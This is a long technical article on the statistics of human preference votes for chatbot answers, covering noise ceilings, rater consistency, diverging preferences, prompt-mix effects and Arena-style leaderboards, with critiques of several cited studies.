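
For the correlation ceiling, researchers often divide each item's raters into two random halves. They average each half's judgments of every item and correlate the two sets of averages to get r. A half contains only half as many raters as the full study, so its average is noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

R is the reliability of the full averages, and √R is the highest correlation anything could have with them. In the earlier example, where raters split 60 to 40 and each item has ten raters, two halves of five would correlate at about 0.17. The correction gives an R of 0.29, and its square root is the ceiling of 0.54.

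In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) call forgetting the square root a common mistake. R limits the share of variance that a model can explain. It is smaller than √R, the limit on a correlation, so using R in place of √R makes the model look closer to perfect than it is.

Maier and colleagues studied a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers test how well an AI model's internal activity predicts recordings of people's brains. They derived formulas for the common estimators of the noise ceiling and compared them with simulations and real recordings, including brain scans of 16 people who watched an episode of *Sherlock*. In simulations of one person's repeated responses under the same conditions, split-half estimates recovered the ceiling for averaged recordings, apart from errors due to short recordings. For single recordings,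 comparing each recording with the average of the others approached the ceiling from below, and including that recording in the average approached it from above.

When the repetitions came from different people, the estimates were too low. The error from split halves shrank as people were added, but for single recordings, both the leave-one-out estimate and the estimate that includes everyone settled below the true ceiling. In the simulations, the estimate that includes everyone, which is supposed to be an upper bound, fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more people.

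The bias arises because each person's brain gets its own version of the AI model, which can learn stable differences that the group average hides. Maier and colleagues note that a single prediction for everyone doesn't have this problem. The ceiling c applies only to predictors that make the same prediction for every rater. If half the raters always prefer the longer answer and the other half always prefer the shorter one, c is 50%, but a predictor tailored to each rater's taste could be right every time.

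Errors that the raters share affect all of these estimates. Maier and colleagues show that noise common to several recordings raises every estimate, because the method counts it as part of the real response. Similarly, if a preference study showed everyone model A's answer on the left, a shared habit of choosing the left answer would look like agreement about quality. Randomizing the order separately for each rater prevents this.

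Reliability estimates are also biased upward when recordings are short and the signal is weak. Some estimates then come out negative by chance, and the usual method replaces these with zero but keeps the ones that are too high. A preference study with few items and nearly equal models could have the same problem if it used that method.

### Adaptive pairing in schools

Some teachers mark essays by comparing them in pairs instead of giving each one a grade. This is called comparative judgment, and it usually turns the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers measure the scores' reliability with scale separation reliability (SSR):

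SSR = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

SSR estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between essays. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes a study that split the assessors into halves and found that SSR closely matched split-half reliability. It also reports a warning about borrowing SSR from exam research, where the measurement model defines scores differently.

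SSR can be too high when each new pair is chosen based on earlier results. Such adaptive schemes usually pair essays with similar scores, since these comparisons should be the most informative. But an essay that wins its first comparisons by luck will then meet others with high scores, some of which were also lucky. If it wins half of these, its Bradley–Terry score stays high. Chance differences can then spread the scores too widely, and SSR counts some of that extra spread as real.

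Tom Bramley demonstrated the inflation in 2015 with simulations, which a critic said didn't resemble real data. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then had 18 judges compare 150 English exam essays through an adaptive scheme, and also collected comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of the same essays. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reanalyzed the data and found strong signs of bias in the published scores, especially those from the adaptive scheme. It attributes the bias to a weak penalty on extreme scores. A stronger penalty pulls scores based on few comparisons towards the middle.

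Public leaderboards also choose their pairs selectively, but the inflation should be much smaller on Arena, where a model typically has thousands of votes. It matters more for a small study that uses adaptive pairing to save money. Researchers can check the scores from such a study by collecting new votes on random pairs, because chance errors in the original results won't carry over.

### Asking the same person twice

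A study can separate differences between people from one person's changes of mind by measuring test–retest consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again.

The formula for c also works for individual raters. If test–retest consistency is t, a predictor with perfect information about each rater's tendencies on each item could be right between t and (1 + √(2t − 1))/2 of the time. Suppose two people agree 66% of the time, but each person repeats 90% of their own choices. A single prediction for everyone could then be right at most 78% of the time, while personalized predictions could be right 90–95% of the time.

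In the long run, t can't be lower than a if the two votes in each comparison are independent. In real retests, people who remember their first choice may repeat it without rereading the answers, which makes t too high. People who get tired, or who notice a factual error only on the second reading, make t too low. A longer gap between the two sessions reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds.

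### A reported ceiling of 87.1%

Denney and DiGiuseppe report both an agreement rate and a ceiling. They tested JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, against human judgments of survey responses. On the 140 pairs of responses that more than one person had judged, two people agreed 75.2% of the time. The paper states that no scorer could match more than 87.1% of the 357 judgments of these pairs, but an agreement rate of 75.2% limits c to (1 + √0.504)/2 = 85.5%.

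The small number of votes per pair explains the difference. Each pair had about 2.5 votes on average, and 87.1% appears to be the share of votes that matched their pair's majority, counting each rater's own vote toward that majority. With two or three votes per pair, this estimate is (1 + a)/2, or 87.6%. It exceeds the limit because the majority is chosen from the same votes it is scored against. When two raters disagree, for example, either answer matches one of the two votes.

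Weighting could account for the remaining half point. Three votes on a response pair allow three comparisons between votes, while two votes allow only one, so response pairs with three votes have more influence on the agreement rate than on the ceiling. For example, suppose 63 response pairs had two votes, with 19 of them split, and 77 had three votes, with 27 of them split. Agreement would be 75.2% and the majority's share 87.1%, both as published. Some response pairs probably had four or more votes, which could also lower the figure.

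The 87.1% limit is correct for those particular votes but too high for predicting new ones. JEV matched 80.1% of the judgments, which leaves it 7 points to gain if the limit is 87.1%, but at most about 5 if it is 85.5%. With only 140 pairs, the agreement rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the upper limit on c could be anywhere from about 81% to 90%.

### The 66% limit in HUMAINE

A predictor's accuracy can also provide a lower bound on the ceiling. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, describes its own study in *The State of HUMAINE*. By June 2026, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States had talked to pairs of anonymous models about topics of their own choice and cast 50,769 decisive votes. Prolific tried to predict each person's choice from the two conversations.

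The best predictors combined measures such as length and hedging with quality scores from a language model, and were right about 66% of the time. Predictors using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were right only 59% of the time. Having a language model read both conversations and choose a winner changed the result by about a point, even when the model also had the rater's past explanations. Prolific also had a language model suggest new features that might explain people's choices. When the model scored these features without seeing who had won, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

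If the 66% holds for new votes, the ceiling is at least 66%, but it could be much higher. The predictors failed mostly on close calls, and they could have failed because they lacked information, such as whether an answer fitted the person's situation. Prolific says it doesn't claim that the remaining 34% is noise, and it plans a test–retest study to find out how much of it is.

However, Prolific also suggests why accuracy might stop near 66%. Participants rated the two models on four qualities and chose an overall winner. A factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated answers, found that one factor explained 65% of the variance in these five responses. Prolific interprets this factor as a general sense of which model was better. It argues that the factor's share of the variance is a natural ceiling on prediction accuracy, and that its closeness to 66% is probably not a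 coincidence.

The argument doesn't work, because the factor analysis measures how closely one person's five responses to a comparison go together. Suppose each person tossed a coin and favored the winner of the toss on all five responses. One factor would explain 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict the winner more than half the time. Suppose instead that the five responses were unrelated but each was fully determined by the conversations. The largest factor would explain only 20% of the variance, but a predictor could be right every time.

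The two percentages are also on different scales. Guessing gets half of all two-way choices right but explains none of the variance. If the predictor's score and the person's underlying preference both follow a normal curve and have a correlation of ρ, the predictor picks the right winner with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

Explaining 65% of the variance in that preference means a ρ of 0.81 and an accuracy of about 80%. An accuracy of 66% means explaining only about 23% of the variance.

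Prolific also concludes that people who commit to a winner mostly agree about which response was better. The 66% gives only weak support for this. Solving the upper limit on c for the agreement rate gives

a ≥ c² + (1 − c)²

so a ceiling of at least 66% guarantees an agreement rate of only 55%. The actual rate could be much higher, but each participant had their own conversations, so the votes can't measure it.

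## Whether disagreement is error or a real difference in preference

Two models can each win half the votes because nobody minds which answer they get, or because half the raters firmly prefer one model and the rest firmly prefer the other. A company could release either model in the first case, but in the second, either choice would disappoint half of its users.

If each person votes once, random choices by indifferent people and a real split in preference can produce the same data. A hundred indifferent people who choose at random cast about 50 votes for A, as does a group in which fifty people love A and fifty love B. A larger sample only brings the win rate closer to 50% in both cases. A tie button would help if indifferent people used it, but most of the consumers in the placebo tests stated a preference between identical potato chips.

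Mark Moody, a market researcher, illustrated the problem in Quirk's with an example about two oatmeal recipes. In a blind test, 250 people prefer recipe A by 55% to 45%. The near-even split could mean that the market has two segments and the company should sell both recipes, or that most people can't taste the difference.

Moody solves this by giving everyone the same pair again later in the interview. In the example, 40 people switch from A to B and 40 switch from B to A, while 97 choose A both times and 73 choose B both times. People who choose at random switch half the time, so Moody doubles the 80 switchers and estimates that 160 of the 250 people can't tell the recipes apart. The other 80 of those 160 chose the same recipe twice by luck, 40 for each recipe. Removing them leaves 57 people who really prefer A and 33 who prefer B, so the near-even result comes from a large indifferent group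 and a smaller divided one.

Moody warns that people with no real preference may switch deliberately to balance their votes. If they do, doubling the number of switchers overestimates how many people have no preference. Doubling also assumes that each person either has a firm preference or guesses. If everyone had a moderate preference and chose their favourite 80% of the time, the same share of people, 68%, would choose consistently (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two votes per person can't distinguish these possibilities, but four can, because guessers split their votes 2–2 more often than people with a moderate preference do.

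### Replicated preference tests

Sensory researchers call a test with several votes per person a replicated preference test. Dubnicka (2013) explains in *A Bayesian Approach to Analyzing Replicated Preference Tests* that these tests measure how consistent people's preferences are and can help separate people who perceive a difference from those who don't.

A common analysis checks whether people's totals vary more than they would if everyone had the same chance of choosing A. It applies the beta-binomial model to people instead of items, drawing each person's probability of choosing A from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. R Documentation's *Beta-binomial and chance-corrected beta-binomial models for over-dispersed binomial data*, the manual page for a program that fits this model, describes it with two quantities:

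μ = α / (α + β)

γ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

Here μ is the average probability of choosing A, and γ measures overdispersion, the extra variation between people. If each person votes n times, the variance of their totals is

nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)γ]

When γ is 0, everyone has the same probability, and when it is close to 1, nearly everyone always repeats their choice. With one vote per person, n − 1 is zero and γ drops out of the formula, so it can't be estimated from single votes.

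Suppose two panels of 20 people each judge the same pair of answers four times:

| Times a person chose A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in panel 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| People in panel 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Both panels give A 40 of 80 votes. If the votes were coin tosses, the totals would have a variance of 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. Panel 1 has a variance of 0.9, which is below 1, so the estimate of γ is 0. Panel 2 has a variance of 2.7, so the estimate is about (2.7 − 1)/3 = 0.57.

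A likelihood-ratio test shows whether chance could explain the extra variation. It compares how probable the votes are under the best-fitting beta-binomial model and under a model with γ fixed at 0. Twice the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is 0 for panel 1 and about 26 for panel 2, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. R Documentation cautions that the resulting p-values are probably a little too large, because γ can't be negative and the tested value of 0 is therefore at the edge of its range.

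Researchers could instead give each person a new prompt every time to keep memory from affecting the votes, but γ would then measure how much people differ in which *model* they favour across prompts. If personal win rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier examples, this γ is only 0.1²/0.25 = 0.04. People can therefore disagree sharply about individual pairs of answers while hardly differing in which model they prefer overall.

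*Measuring Simple Preferences* also considers triangle tests, in which people get three samples, two of them identical, and try to pick the odd one out. These tests identify tasters who can't perceive a difference. They are less useful for chatbot answers, because raters can easily see that two answers differ and still not care which they get.

### Error, taste or no preference

Many people who collect preference votes assume that raters share a standard of quality and apply it imperfectly. On this view, disagreement comes from vague instructions, insufficient skill or carelessness, and the remedy is to train raters, clarify the guidelines and take a majority vote. Some developers also remove disputed items. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original public version of HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings from Nvidia, left out the samples with high disagreement.

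Zhang and colleagues argue instead that most disagreement reflects what different people want. Fleisig (2026), in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, likewise uses disagreement to help build models that work for a whole population. A rater who marks down a ten-line answer because they wanted two lines has made no error. If a company trained such raters to reward long answers, agreement would rise, but the win rate would then measure how well the models follow the company's guidelines.

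*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds a third possibility, that a rater has no preference until asked for one. The paper draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. He attributed this to many respondents answering without a real opinion.

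These views predict different relationships between the agreement rate a and test–retest consistency t. If the two votes in each comparison are independent, then

t − a = 2 × (variance between people in the probability of choosing A)

averaged over items. If all disagreement comes from momentary slips around a shared standard, everyone has the same probability on a given item, so people disagree with themselves as often as with each other and t equals a. If people have stable tastes, t is higher than a. If nobody has a preference, both are close to 50%.

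Dividing t − a by 1 − a gives the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people. In the earlier example of 66% agreement and 90% consistency, that share is 0.24/0.34, or 71%.

Stable differences can also come from different interpretations of the question, not just different tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Each could vote consistently, so repeating the items wouldn't reveal the different interpretations, but defining "helpful" more precisely and collecting new votes might.

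### What repeated judgments have found

The most direct measurement for chatbot answers is a small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. That 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

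A change to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. Random choices, with "about the same" chosen as often as in the main study, would have matched people's earlier choices only about 41% of the time, so the raters did have some stable preferences. But each person judged answers written for their own questions and memories. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so there is no rate of agreement between raters to compare with the 68%.

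Two studies of other tasks compared people with themselves and with each other. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labeled techniques of social influence, then relabeled some of the material after a long period of practice. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.319 between annotators in the first round and averaged 0.442 between each annotator's first and second rounds, so they disagreed with their own earlier labels only about 18% less than with other people's. Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, which would make the annotators look less consistent than they were.

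Agreement between annotators rose only slightly with practice, to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and hardly changed among non-experts. This suggests that practice alone doesn't lead people to a shared standard, though it doesn't show whether training with feedback or clearer instructions would.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a larger gap between how well annotators agreed with each other and how well they agreed with themselves. Annotators rated how similar two model answers were, and alpha between annotators was 0.373 for overall similarity, 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. But annotators were highly consistent when they rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. In the second round, they also gave the top similarity score to 15 of 16 pairs of identical answers, so carelessness probably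 doesn't explain the low agreement. The annotators apparently had different but stable ideas of what makes two answers similar.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

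The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot. Another four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a genuine but unsettled opinion. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, and the researchers assigned the causes using their own judgment of the content. A changed score also doesn't necessarily mean a changed choice, since someone who grades every answer more harshly the second time can still prefer the same one.

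Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave prompts harmfulness scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise that averages out. But part of the relationship could come from the scale, because an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

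### Items, annotators or the form of the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came closest to measuring both kinds of agreement on chatbot answers. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers from data published by Anthropic. Two people judged each pair. Each person chose the better answer in one session and rated each answer from 1 to 5 in another. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

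Two annotators comparing answers side by side gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time. A verdict derived from one person's ratings matched that person's own side-by-side choice 60% of the time. By weighted kappa, which counts a reversal as worse than a change to "no preference", people agreed with themselves somewhat more (0.50) than with each other (0.40). Changing the form of the question thus caused nearly as much disagreement as changing the person. People would probably agree with themselves more than 60% of the time if the format stayed the same.

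Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether annotators disagreed on the same items in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if two annotators' scores differed by at least three points, which happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 25%. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends mostly on the annotators and the format.

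The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two votes are a poor measure of how much an item divides people. If the same items were ambiguous in both formats, and each had an independent 25% chance of producing a large disagreement in each format, the overlap would still be only 25%. The two formats also measure different kinds of disagreement, since differences in leniency affect ratings but not choices.

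### The causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues studied the content of the answers that people disagreed about. They used HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair of answers, and MultiPref, with four. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2 diverged.

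The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each collection. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each to check their agreement on the causes, and kappa was just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
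| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal or caution for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and other faults | 14% | 24% |

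Training and fact-checking could reduce disagreement over errors, and clearer prompts could reduce disagreement over interpretation. Neither would resolve disagreement over how long an answer should be. Instructions could set a length rule, but that would replace the raters' preferences with the company's.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement. The labels make this plausible but don't prove it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators to judge the same answers again. Differences in length, for example, wouldn't explain the disagreement if they were just as common when annotators agreed. The share of disagreement attributed to each cause is also uncertain by about ten percentage points because the samples are small.

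### Personal style, demographics and country in HUMAINE

Prolific's HUMAINE study found recurring patterns in how people judge. In about 42% of decisive votes, participants favored the overall winner on all four of the study's qualities, or on three with one tie. In 41%, they favored the winner on fewer qualities and judged the rest tied. In the remaining 17%, they chose a winner they had judged worse on at least one quality.

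Prolific divided these patterns more finely and looked at 9,681 people who had made at least two comparisons. On average, a person repeated a pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even when the models and topics changed. People's past votes also helped predict whether they would pick a winner or declare a tie.

Some of this consistency may come from habits in filling in forms. A person who quickly gives the same answer to all five questions will appear to have a stable style of judging. Prolific also found that a rater's past judgments barely helped predict which model the rater would choose, so a recurring style is not evidence of a stable preference for particular models.

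Demographics explained very little. Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05 between demographics and judging patterns, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. It also says that age, country, education and ethnicity together account for about 1% of how people judge, but that figure comes from a measure of how much people wrote in optional comments.

Country still affected the rankings. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places lower. A difference between countries can be too small to predict one person's vote but still change a model's average. Suppose a model wins 51% of votes in one country and 49% in the other against the same opponents. Country then explains only 0.04% of the variance in individual votes, but the model's score differs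 by 14 Elo points between the two countries, or about six places among Arena's top fifteen.

The rank differences for single models are uncertain. HUMAINE averages about 2,000 decisive votes per model, so if the two countries contributed equally, each country's score would have a confidence interval of roughly ±22 Elo points. The pattern across several related models is harder to attribute to chance.

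### Experts and crowdworkers in *Whose Gold?*

Choosing between experts and crowdworkers could matter more than choosing between countries. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's developers had assumed that raters within each group don't vary.

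With only two raters per group, a group's majority often depends on how the analyst resolves a split, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

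Two pairs of people from a single pool would also produce such reversals, so these figures don't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If the pool split 80 to 20 on every item, with no ties, the pairs would choose opposite winners on about 11% of the items where both were unanimous. Comparing two experts with two others would provide a baseline, but MultiPref has only two experts per item.

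The models' win rates offer better evidence of a difference between the groups. Replacing experts with crowdworkers changed the six win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Random variation in the votes alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point if each model took part in a third of the comparisons. Some of the extra variation could still come from the tastes of the particular people in each group.

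The ranking of the six models did not change in either data set. In MultiPref it also stayed the same under four of five ways of handling split verdicts. The fifth, which gave A priority over a tie and a tie priority over B, changed the ranks of four models. Jha attributes this to raters having chosen B 1.78 times as often as A.

An unchanged ranking of six models says little about larger leaderboards, where models are closer together. Jha estimates that the change of raters shifts the gap between two models with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbours swap places if the shift is larger than the gap between them and in the opposite direction. Spreading different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates gives:

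| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, and there are only six models to check this against. Jha supports it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the items and recomputes both rankings. The rankings differed in 28% of the samples, the same as the estimate for six models. But that estimate assumes evenly spaced models, and two of the real models used in the bootstrap were only 0.8 points apart. With the real gaps, the same calculation gives about a 60% chance of a swap, so the match is probably a coincidence. The 0.86 figure is better read as an illustration of how quickly the risk grows. A single swap between near-equal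 models is also a small change, and some swaps would happen if a second group of experts replaced the first.

The choice of raters also affects how accurate a judge model appears. Jha had three judge models, two from Qwen and one from Google, each evaluate 2,500 MultiPref comparisons with the responses shown in both orders. On items where a judge gave the same verdict both times, it agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three judges. The first judge agreed with the crowd majority 53.8% of the time and with the expert majority 46.9% of the time.

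The evidence for this lean is modest. When Jha included all items, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero. A first run of the second judge, with half as many items, also failed to meet the standard Jha had set in advance. Jha first attributed the lean to noisy labels but withdrew that explanation because the judges least affected by answer order leaned least towards the crowd. Judge models may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but Jha had no information about that data and couldn't test the idea.

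## What is lost in averaging over prompt types

The choice of prompts can change a win rate as much as the choice of raters. If every prompt belongs to exactly one type, the overall win rate is the average of the win rates on each type, weighted by that type's share of the prompts:

W = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + … + w_kW_k

The shares w add up to 1 and make up the prompt mix. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B on coding prompts and 45% on conversation:

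| Share of coding prompts | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 48% |
| 33.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 57% |

Model A wins overall only if more than a third of the prompts are about code. Two studies with the same raters can therefore produce different winners if their shares of coding prompts differ, and collecting more votes will only narrow the confidence interval around each result. Changing the share of coding prompts by 10 percentage points changes A's win rate by 1.5 points, or about 10 Elo points, which is enough to move a model several places near the top of Arena's leaderboard.

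The formula works for win rates but not for Elo points. If A leads B by 400 points on half the prompts and ties with B on the rest, the average lead is 200 points. But A's win rate is the average of 91% and 50%, or 70.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only 151 points. One prompt can also belong to several Arena categories, as *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) notes, so the category scores are not separate parts of the overall score.

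Visitors determine most of Arena's prompt mix. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 into 400 narrow topics and 8 broad ones. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, which the researchers attribute to the many software developers and AI practitioners among the voters. With that share of coding prompts, model A would lose, with a win rate of 49.5%.

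More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner on 79% of them, compared with 72.5% of all prompts, and Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary. The effect on the rankings must be small, because greetings received less than 1% of the votes. Even if all those votes were random, they would shrink a typical margin by less than a hundredth of its size.

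In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter that limits how many copies of the most common prompts are kept and removes about 10% of all votes. The filter stops a fashionable test question from dominating the results, but it also gives a question that many people really ask less weight than its share of use.

### When unequal sampling reverses a comparison

Averaging can even reverse a result that holds for every type of prompt, an effect called Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well language models avoid statistical mistakes, includes data on a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group.

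On a leaderboard, this can happen when two models face a common opponent on different prompts. Suppose A and B each play 1,000 comparisons against model C:

| | Coding: votes | Coding: win rate | Conversation: votes | Conversation: win rate | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 40% | 200 | 70% | 46% |
| Model B | 200 | 35% | 800 | 65% | 59% |

A's win rate against C is 5 percentage points higher than B's on both prompt types, but B's overall win rate is 13 percentage points higher because most of its prompts were of the type on which C is weak. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these votes would put B 91 Elo points ahead of A and predict that B beats A 63% of the time. If both models had been tested on an even mix of the two types, A would lead by 35 Elo points.

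Direct comparisons between A and B can't produce this reversal, because both models answer the same prompts. If A wins more than half the votes on every type, any weighted average of those win rates is also above half. Indirect comparisons can produce it, and a leaderboard with hundreds of models depends on them. Arena picks models at random for each prompt, so models active at the same time get similar mixes of prompts, but the mix changes over the years as models are added and removed. Giving rare pairings more weight, as Arena does, doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the mix of prompts within each pairing unchanged.

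### Arena's votes from direct chats

Arena's prompt mix shifted in May 2026, when the site began counting votes from direct chats, in which a user talks to one model. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two randomly selected models. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals. Their prompts also follow earlier conversation, are longer and harder, and more often involve coding and instruction following.

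Suppose coding makes up 30% of ordinary prompts and 50% of prompts from direct chats, and direct chats supply 30% of all votes. Coding's share of all votes is then 36% rather than 30%. This raises model A's win rate in the first example from 49.5% to 50.4%, so A overtakes B although neither model has changed.

The new votes also had two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit. In a simplified version, the log-odds that the left answer wins are

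θ_L − θ_R + γ₁D + γ₂S

D is 1 for a vote from a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the left model comes from the same company as the earlier turns, −1 if the right model does, and 0 if both or neither do. The fit estimates γ₁ and γ₂ together with the models' scores, so the scores no longer include the two advantages.

Random placement would cancel the preference for the left on average, but not the company effect, because a company whose models are used in many direct chats would benefit more often than its rivals. The correction removes this advantage, including any part that reflects a real preference. People who chose to chat with a company's model may like its answers more than other visitors do.

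Neither term corrects for the change in the prompt mix. Models that left Arena before March 2026 have no votes from direct chats, so comparing them with current models carries some risk of Simpson's paradox.

### Separate rankings for groups of votes

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that Arena's single ranking hides several groups with consistent but conflicting preferences. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to votes grouped by language, language family, task and combinations of these, which gave 389 rankings including the global one.

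When the researchers ranked models within individual language families, each of the global top five landed an average of 5 to 14 places from its global rank. xAI's Grok 4, third overall, ranked last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Scores were also far more spread out within language groups than in the global ranking, which the researchers interpret as agreement among speakers of the same language.

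Much of this could come from small groups. Moondra and colleagues kept every group with at least 50 votes, but ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 differences in score. With so few votes per model, some ranking will fit nearly all the votes even if every voter chose at random, and the scores will be very far apart. The researchers also judged each group's ranking on the votes they had used to fit it. Rankings by task alone, which draw on much larger groups, looked similar to the global one. Grok 4's last place may also come from having few votes, because xAI released the model in July 2025, near the end of the period the data cover.

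The paper also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposing vote on the same pair of models. If the more popular model in a pair wins a share p of the votes, the share that cancels is 2(1 − p), so 72% corresponds to an average split of about 64 to 36. This is the split expected between two models 100 Elo points apart. It could come from groups with opposite tastes, or from everyone sharing one standard and applying it with some error.

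Models can be distinguishable even when their scores fall in a narrow range. Moondra and colleagues state that the 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website implies a win rate of 53%, but on Arena's scale it implies 57%. The gap is also several times the width of a typical confidence interval near the top of the leaderboard, so there are enough votes to detect it easily.

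The researchers propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. They count a vote as covered if a ranking gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning. At a threshold of 65%, the global ranking covered 21% of votes, while a set of five covered more than 96%. The five came from Thai prompts, Dutch prompts about creativity, Japanese prompts about mathematics, Arabic prompts about code and Romanian prompts that needed specialist knowledge.

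The 96% doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that most users belong to one of five "preference clusters", because a vote counts as covered if *any* of the five rankings fits it. A random ranking that is always fully confident picks the right winner half the time. Five such rankings would all be wrong on only 1 vote in 32, so they would cover 97%. A stronger test would use each vote's language and prompt to choose one ranking before looking at the result, and would include only votes that were not used in the fit.

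### Predicting scores from the prompt

A method from Arena's own researchers has passed a test of this kind. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley–Terry score for each competing model on that prompt. The researchers replaced the language model's next-word predictor with a component that outputs these scores, then trained the model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

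The ordinary leaderboard predicted 41,507 votes held out of training somewhat better than a coin toss. The prompt-specific scores improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on a coin toss. The differences between prompts are therefore real and partly predictable. By the method's estimates, OpenAI's o1-mini was much better than an early GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

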